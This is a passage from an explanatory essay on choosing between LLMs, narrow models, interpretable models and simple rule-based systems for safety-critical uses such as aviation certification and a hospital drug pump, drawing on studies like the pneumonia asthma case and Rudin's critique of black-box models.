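Rules like these protect people only if companies cannot avoid them by redefining "safe". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies are doing this. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. They focus mainly on military AI, but they warn that military standards can set precedents for civilian ones.

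A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people and a design target of one per 100 million. In a city of a million people, that would mean 100 deaths a year at the limit and one death a century at the target. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should calculate such risks and public institutions should decide how much risk to accept.

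Nobody has made that decision for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken it over, and justify looser limits by citing a race with China and speculative threats to human existence. They also accuse these groups of using the terms of safety engineering without their meaning. For example, an engineer's safety case argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer that tests a model before anyone has chosen a use for it cannot make that argument, even if it calls its document a safety case.

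This is a fair criticism of many companies' voluntary frameworks, and Bloomfield and Rushby similarly criticized weak tests. It is less fair to the AI safety movement as a whole, since many people who worry about human extinction want development to slow down. It also does not describe most of the regulators in this section. EASA writes that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and the draft aviation standard keeps learned models out of the most dangerous functions. Utah's waiver for Doctronic is a better example of what Khlaaf and Myers West fear, although public officials granted it and can withdraw it.

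### What the old standards may keep out

The main reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that older standards were written for a different kind of software. SAE International and EUROCAE point out that certification has relied on code that people can read and trace to requirements, which neural networks do not have, however safely they behave. Waymo's crash record suggests that requiring such code can lead to more injuries.

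Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for AI. They argue that AI fails in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict, so engineers should treat it like any other dangerous technology, even when it does a person's job. They also point out that companies have used misleading comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable software. These are good reasons to make comparisons carefully, but they don't justify ignoring what happens without the AI.

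Nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024, in a population of about 340 million. That rate, about 1.2 deaths per 10,000 people, is above Starr's upper limit for nuclear power. If driverless cars prevented 95% of these deaths, they would save about 37,000 lives a year, but the remaining death rate would still be almost 600 times his design target. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that Starr's numbers were for reactors and that a democratic debate might produce different ones for roads. It might, but legislators could not choose a sensible number without considering how many people human drivers kill.

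The two sides are also partly arguing about different things. Khlaaf and Myers West defend limits on how much harm is acceptable, while their critics object to rules about how a company must prove that it meets those limits. A regulator can keep the limits and accept new kinds of proof. EASA tries to do this with its operational domains, and its concept paper would also let companies gather data in "shadow operations", where a system runs alongside the real operation without controlling it. But new kinds of proof help only if they can show that a system meets the limit. They might do so for a function that is allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours, but for one that is allowed to fail once in a billion hours, accepting a trial instead of an analysis of the software would in practice mean accepting a weaker limit, as Khlaaf and Myers West fear.

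EASA's concept paper goes further and would give some credit for lives saved. Certifiers have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and ignored the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, if an EASA board agrees. A function that would normally need level B might then need only level C, the highest level in the draft standard for machine learning. This would relax the requirements, but a public agency proposed it openly and asked for comments, which is much closer to Starr's idea of how to set thresholds than a company's private decision is. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* adds that EASA would never give this credit where a failure could be catastrophic.

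## When a simpler system is the better choice

CISA advises plant operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI, and Dobbe thinks a less complex system may be the better choice in many safety-critical uses. What a company gains from this advice depends on what it uses instead. These are some of the hospital's options for its pump:

| Simpler system | Example at the pump | What it makes possible |
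|---|---|---|
| Physical interlock | A clamp that shuts the tube when someone takes it out of the pump | It works whatever the software does, and a technician can test it by hand and replace it |
| Fixed rules | "Lower the rate by one step if blood pressure is above the target" | Engineers can specify every case, often prove that the code follows the specification, and correct one rule at a time |
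| Statistical formula | An estimate of kidney function from age, sex, weight and a blood test | A pharmacist can recalculate any result, and researchers can test the formula on other patients |
| Interpretable model | A sum of learned curves, one for each measurement | Doctors can look for curves that make no medical sense and correct them |
| Small network for one task | The dosing network with twelve inputs | Nobody can read it, but testers can cover its inputs more thoroughly, and verifiers can sometimes prove limits on its outputs |

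An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Because it learns from data, as a neural network does, it can learn the same mistakes, but people have a better chance of finding them.

### The model that got asthma backwards

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). One common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of records, the networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a formula that gives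 each factor a weight and converts the total into a probability.

The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky for real patients. They had also tried a program that learns readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have turned away people who badly needed treatment.

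Suppose 20% of these patients would die without intensive care and 5% with it, and 90% receive it. The records will then show that 6.5% died, compared with about 11% of all pneumonia patients in one of the datasets. The 6.5% is correct for patients treated under current practice, but it would be dangerous to use it to predict how many would die at home.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received intensive care too. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that learning such patterns raises a model's test score. The model would suit a health insurer, but it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

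The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew how to fix that, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they could not tell what other mistakes the networks had learned. Perhaps the networks also underestimated the risk to pregnant women, who might have received more aggressive treatment too. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers chose it because they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

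Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues built a model that was easier to correct than a network and about as accurate. It adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few terms for pairs of factors:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

The pneumonia version has 46 single factors and 10 pairs, and doctors can view each of these 56 terms as a graph. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees. The old neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data.

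The asthma graph again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and a doctor could set the graph to zero or redraw it. In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. The heart rate graph looked odd because the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had entered zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured.

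### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Companies often answer complaints about opacity by adding a second model to explain the opaque one. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should use an interpretable model instead. An explanation cannot match the opaque model in every case, because the company could then use the explanation and discard the opaque model. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% of the explanations are wrong. Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly may give the wrong reasons.

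Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Its calculation needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A judge also can't easily tell which facts the score already includes, and many may not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Yet Rudin reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for:

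- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

A computer found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a shorter list. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it removes at least one error per 100 predictions. The search is hard in general, but for this dataset it took less than a minute.

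COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, so it shows little about neural networks. Rudin claims more broadly that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, complex models are often hardly more accurate than simple ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the method did.

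She suggests that regulators could forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models perform. Both proposals are reasonable, and even the stronger one would allow opaque models wherever they perform better.

The choice is harder when the opaque model performs better. *Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models that warn of cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements and detects 75% of cases, and the other uses hundreds and detects 85%. Out of 1,000 cardiac arrests, the opaque model would warn of 100 more. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

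That argument is right if "results" means what happens to patients. It is weaker if "results" means scores on old records, because the pneumonia networks also had the best scores. A hospital could measure the effect on patients with a trial in which doctors act on the warnings. *Stop comparing spells* adds that when an interpretable model performs worse, it is often because nobody has put enough work into it.

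### Broad models against narrow ones

LLMs have no such advantage in accuracy on many medical predictions. Four comparisons show how much the results depend on the data. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) predicted which patients would leave hospital within a day. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in hospital from both tables of measurements and written notes. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* examined predictions of which emergency patients would come back and need admission. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examined predictions of which late-stage cancer trials would run to completion.

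| Prediction | AUC of the LLM | AUC of the narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving hospital within a day | GPT-4: 0.629 | Boosted decision trees: 0.847 |
| Death in hospital, from tables | GPT-5: 0.813 | Network for patient records: 0.943 |
| Death in hospital, from the first day's notes | GPT-5: 0.898 | Smaller medical language model: 0.880 |
| Return to hospital, at one of two centres | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.746 | Boosted decision trees: 0.723 |
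| Completion of cancer trials | Claude Opus 5.5: 0.923 | Decision tree: about 0.715 |

The narrow models did best on tabular data with many past cases. They were not necessarily readable, since boosting combines many small trees, so these results support specialisation more than interpretability. At the second centre in the emergency study, however, plain logistic regression did about as well as the LLM and cost much less.

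Other studies of tables and sensor readings mostly agree. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 LLMs on seven clinical tasks, and only one beat the conventional methods, on one measure of one task. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that LLMs were worse than a forest of decision trees at ranking patients by risk, for every type of cancer tested. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (2026), the better of two LLMs scored about 10% below the best specialised detector. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) found that an LLM at best came close to matching a simple statistical rule. One of its typical mistakes was to report a spike in airflow as a fault, when an expert would expect such a spike on a hot afternoon.

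The gap seems to come largely from a lack of training on the task. In *TRIAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 without extra training did much worse than small specialised models at predicting risks from irregular medical measurements. But a language model trained for the task averaged 57.4 out of 100, slightly ahead of the best small model at 55.5. This training removes some of the convenience of a general-purpose model, because the hospital again needs past cases and a fixed task.

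The broad model has an advantage where past cases are scarce. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* reports that LLMs did better than conventional models when only 10 or 20 patients were available as examples. With 10 examples, LLMs did about as well as conventional models with 50. A hospital that treats a rare disease may never have enough patients to train a narrow model.

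The newest models may also be catching up with simpler systems on tabular data. The hospital comparisons used models no newer than GPT-5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 beat the decision tree on cancer trials by a wide margin. Some of that margin came from memory, since every trial had finished before the model's training data ended, and the model could give the exact registry number for 69% of them. Without the enrolment figures, it scored 0.919 on the trials whose numbers it could give and 0.849 on the rest. The lower score is still impressive, although the model may have remembered some of those trials without recalling their numbers.

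### Letting the LLM read and a small program decide

LLMs are good at reading notes, so an obvious design is to have one turn the notes into a table for a narrow model, which is good at using tables. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested this with 1,200 invented emergency patients and six standard medical calculators. The LLM marked each fact as present, absent or unknown, and had to quote the words that supported it. If the exact quotation did not appear in the note, ordinary code changed the fact to unknown. The code then worked out which unknown facts could change the decision and asked the clinician only about those.

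One of the calculators estimates how fast the kidneys clear waste from the blood. For a man, with creatinine (a waste product) in milligrams per decilitre, the formula is:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine)

Suppose a note gives a man's age as 70 and his creatinine as 1.4 but omits his weight, which could be anything from 45 to 130 kg. His creatinine clearance is then between 31 and 90 millilitres a minute. That range spans two of the study's three categories (below 30, 30 to 60, and 60 or more), so the code has to prompt for his weight. If his creatinine were 4.5, his clearance would be between 10 and 28, which is in the lowest category whatever he weighed, so the code would not prompt for it.

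This design chose the right category in 99.4% of cases and asked about half as many questions as a program that asked for every missing fact. When Vera Zúñiga had the code treat missing facts as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and the code put 8.5% of patients in too low a category. The same convention had spoiled the heart-rate graph in the pneumonia study.

Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent that made the whole decision, was about as accurate at 99.6%. It was more accurate than the split design on messy notes (99.8% against 98.6%). But when the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong or vague answers, the agent was right 83.5% of the time and the split design 87.0%. The agent also answered before it had enough information in 2.7% of those cases, which the code never did. The best argument for the split design is therefore that engineers can check how it decides, with little or no loss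 of accuracy. It also worked with a small language model on a laptop, so a hospital would not have to depend on a supplier that changes its LLM every few months.

Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, used a similar design to diagnose appendicitis in children. An LLM extracted the facts, simple checks removed impossible values, and boosted trees estimated the risk. This system was more accurate overall than LLMs that made the diagnosis themselves, and it missed fewer cases of appendicitis. Several of the LLMs also performed much worse when the researchers put the same sentences in a different order.

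In both studies, LLMs wrote the notes from known facts, so real notes would probably be harder. The checks can also miss errors, such as a temperature of 37.8 °C instead of 38.7 °C, which is wrong but possible, or an exact quotation that describes last month's visit. Carchidi wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on "neuro-symbolic" systems, a broad family that combines neural networks with explicit rules. Some useful versions, like these two, can be built from existing parts.

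### Where simple models fall short

Simple systems cannot do some tasks, such as recognising pedestrians or spoken orders, and a short formula cannot cover everything that might happen at a road junction. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but such a model is still far more complicated than one made of three rules about age and past crimes. For these tasks, the realistic choice is between a narrow opaque model and a broad one.

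A simple model can also be wrong. The asthma mistake appeared in both the readable rules and logistic regression, and the wheels-up alarm that went off after every take-off had only three lines of code. Readability helps only if someone who knows the subject reads the model and recognises the mistake.

*No silver bullet* argues that people often cannot work out by inspection why even an interpretable model gave a particular answer. For example, a decision tree might check five facts about a patient when two of them already determine the result, and a reader would wrongly conclude that all five mattered. The paper recommends having a computer find the shortest correct explanation. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how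 the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

These findings are consistent with the pneumonia study, in which specialists had time to review the model term by term before anyone used it. A nurse who has to approve a dose in half a minute is more like the people estimating apartment prices. A hospital should therefore value an interpretable model mainly for the review it allows before use, and should not expect it to make nurses much better at catching errors.

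### Using the broad model as a designer

The hospital could also have an LLM design a simple system, and then run only that system. Engineers would have months to examine the design, and it would stay the same when the LLM's developer released a new version. The risk is that the LLM makes a mistake in the design that nobody notices.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, tested whether LLMs would repeat the asthma mistake. They asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk from past records. In the healthcare task, some patients had been enrolled in an extra-care scheme, and the programs were meant to predict what each patient's care would cost without it. One solution is to train the programs only on patients who were not enrolled.

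When the request did not mention the problem, the five newest models dealt with it in only 3 of 150 healthcare responses (2%). Another 40% of responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not correct it in the code. When the request explained in plain language how the programme affected costs and what the prediction was for, the models got it right about 99% of the time. They could therefore apply the solution but rarely did so without that explanation, so a hospital that had not thought of the problem would probably get flawed code.

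Even the correct code depends on assumptions, including that enough similar patients did not get the extra care. Nearly all the asthma patients in the pneumonia study may have gone to intensive care, which would have violated this assumption. When the newest models were told to train only on untreated patients, just 11% of their healthcare responses mentioned any such assumption. Human experts may not make up for these omissions. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert analysts followed an AI agent's preferences in 86% of choices, even though the researchers had assigned those preferences at random.

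LLMs can also write ordinary code together with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof, so it does not matter that an opaque model wrote the code and proof. This is probably the best use of general-purpose AI in safety-critical software, because the result can be more trustworthy than code that people write and test in the usual way.

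A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Suppose the hospital specifies that the pump must never exceed a maximum rate. A program that always sets the rate to zero would meet this specification, but the patient would get no drug. The hospital therefore also has to specify when the pump must deliver the drug, how quickly it must respond, and what it must do if a sensor fails.

An LLM could write the specification too, but then a single misunderstanding could affect the specification, the code and the proof. If one of the AI agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment had put its wrong circle into a formal specification, the proof would have succeeded even though the program was wrong. People who understand the task therefore need to read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the code and the proof.

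The documents around the code need the same care. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had LLMs write parts of an engineering document that experts had already written. Text-comparison software could not tell the best results from the experts' version, but close reading revealed serious flaws. The LLMs set requirements too early, gave numbers without support and specified details that should have stayed open. These were general design documents rather than safety analyses, and newer models may do better. Unsupported numbers are especially dangerous in a safety analysis, though people write them too, as AECL did for the Therac-25.

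### Five questions to ask in order

Before choosing a general-purpose model for a safety-critical job, a company can ask:

1. **Can someone specify the task?** If engineers can write down the right output for every input, they should build the system from rules, perhaps with an LLM's help.
2. **Are the inputs bounded?** If they are a few measurements with known ranges and there are plenty of past cases, a formula or a narrow model will probably do as well as an LLM. If they are free text, an LLM may be useful for turning them into such measurements.
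3. **Can something simpler check the outputs cheaply?** If so, the model can be wrong fairly often without hurting anyone.
4. **Is there a safe state, and enough time to reach it?** If not, the model itself has to be as reliable as the whole system, which testing can seldom show.
5. **What do people lose without the broad model?** The company should compare the model with the best simple system it can build, and measure what happens to people rather than scores on old records.

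Asking the questions in this order saves work, because the first two may settle the matter before anyone runs a trial. The answer to the last question can justify more effort on the others. Penda's clinicians had few colleagues to ask, so a tool that left the decision to them was worth building. But even a large benefit does not provide a safe state where none exists.

Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, propose a different method for engineering work. They rate each use of an LLM on a four-level scale for how independently the LLM acts and a three-level scale for how much damage a mistake could do. Together, the two ratings give a risk level, from minimal to high, with matching precautions. This is a quick way to decide how closely to check an LLM, but it assumes the company has already decided to use one.

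### The drug pump, one job at a time

The supplier offered the hospital one LLM that reads the chart and sets the rate. Asking the five questions about that offer as a whole gives muddled answers, because it combines jobs with very different needs. Suppose the drug raises blood pressure, acts within minutes and wears off quickly. The hospital can then separate reading the notes, proposing a dose and enforcing the limit:

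| Question | Reading the notes | Proposing a dose | Enforcing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone specify it? | Yes, the form must match the chart | Partly, a protocol covers ordinary patients | Yes, in a few lines |
| Are the inputs bounded? | No | Yes, if it uses only the form and the monitor | Yes, the proposed rate and the weight |
| Is there a cheap check? | For some mistakes | For dangerous doses, but not for the best dose | Yes, testers can try every combination |
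| Is there a safe state? | Leave the field blank and ask the nurse | Return to the protocol | Hold the rate at the limit and sound an alarm |
| What is lost without an LLM? | Staff time, and details that people overlook | Unknown without a trial | Nothing |
| Best choice | LLM with checks | Protocol, or a narrow model that beats it | Ordinary code and an interlock |

The choice is easiest for **enforcing the limit**. The code sets the pump to the lower of the proposed rate and the highest rate allowed for the patient's weight. A computer can test all 201,000 combinations of the 1,000 possible rates and 201 possible weights in seconds. An LLM could write this code and prove it correct, as long as a pharmacist and an engineer agree on the specification.

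The code that checks the dose must not get the patient's weight from the LLM that reads the chart. If the LLM recorded 170 kg for a patient who weighs 71 kg, both the proposed dose and the limit could be 2.4 times too high. The code should use the weight from the scales in the bed, and stop for a nurse's confirmation if it differs much from the weight in the chart. A fixed maximum dose for all patients would give some protection if the scales also failed.

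The hospital has most reason to avoid using the LLM to propose a dose. A fixed protocol that adjusts the dose rate according to the patient's blood pressure, weight and current rate has about 60 million possible combinations of inputs if each is a whole number. Testing them all at 100,000 a second takes ten minutes and shows whether the code follows the protocol. The hospital can then concentrate on whether the protocol is good medicine.

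If doctors think patients could do better, the hospital can train an interpretable model or a narrow network on past cases, but it has to watch for a version of the asthma mistake. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. A model trained on these records might link high doses to death and propose doses that are too low. In an interpretable model, a doctor could see that the curve relating dose to risk of death looked suspicious. Correcting the curve would require a trial or a careful analysis of similar patients who received different doses, because its true shape would otherwise be unknown.

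Reading the notes is the job that suits the LLM. It fills in a form with the facts the protocol needs, such as the target blood pressure and other drugs the patient is taking, and quotes the chart for each one. Ordinary code checks the quotations, units and ranges, and keeps missing facts marked as unknown. If a missing fact could change the dose, the code prompts the nurse for it. The hospital can test the LLM's work on a few thousand charts with known answers, as it would test the copying of patients' weights.

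The LLM can also look for reasons why the protocol might not suit a patient, such as a rare disease or a note about a bad reaction five years ago. It should only be able to flag the case for a pharmacist, not change the dose. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of the pharmacist's time. If the LLM misses something, the patient gets the same treatment as they would have without it, as long as staff still look for such cases themselves.
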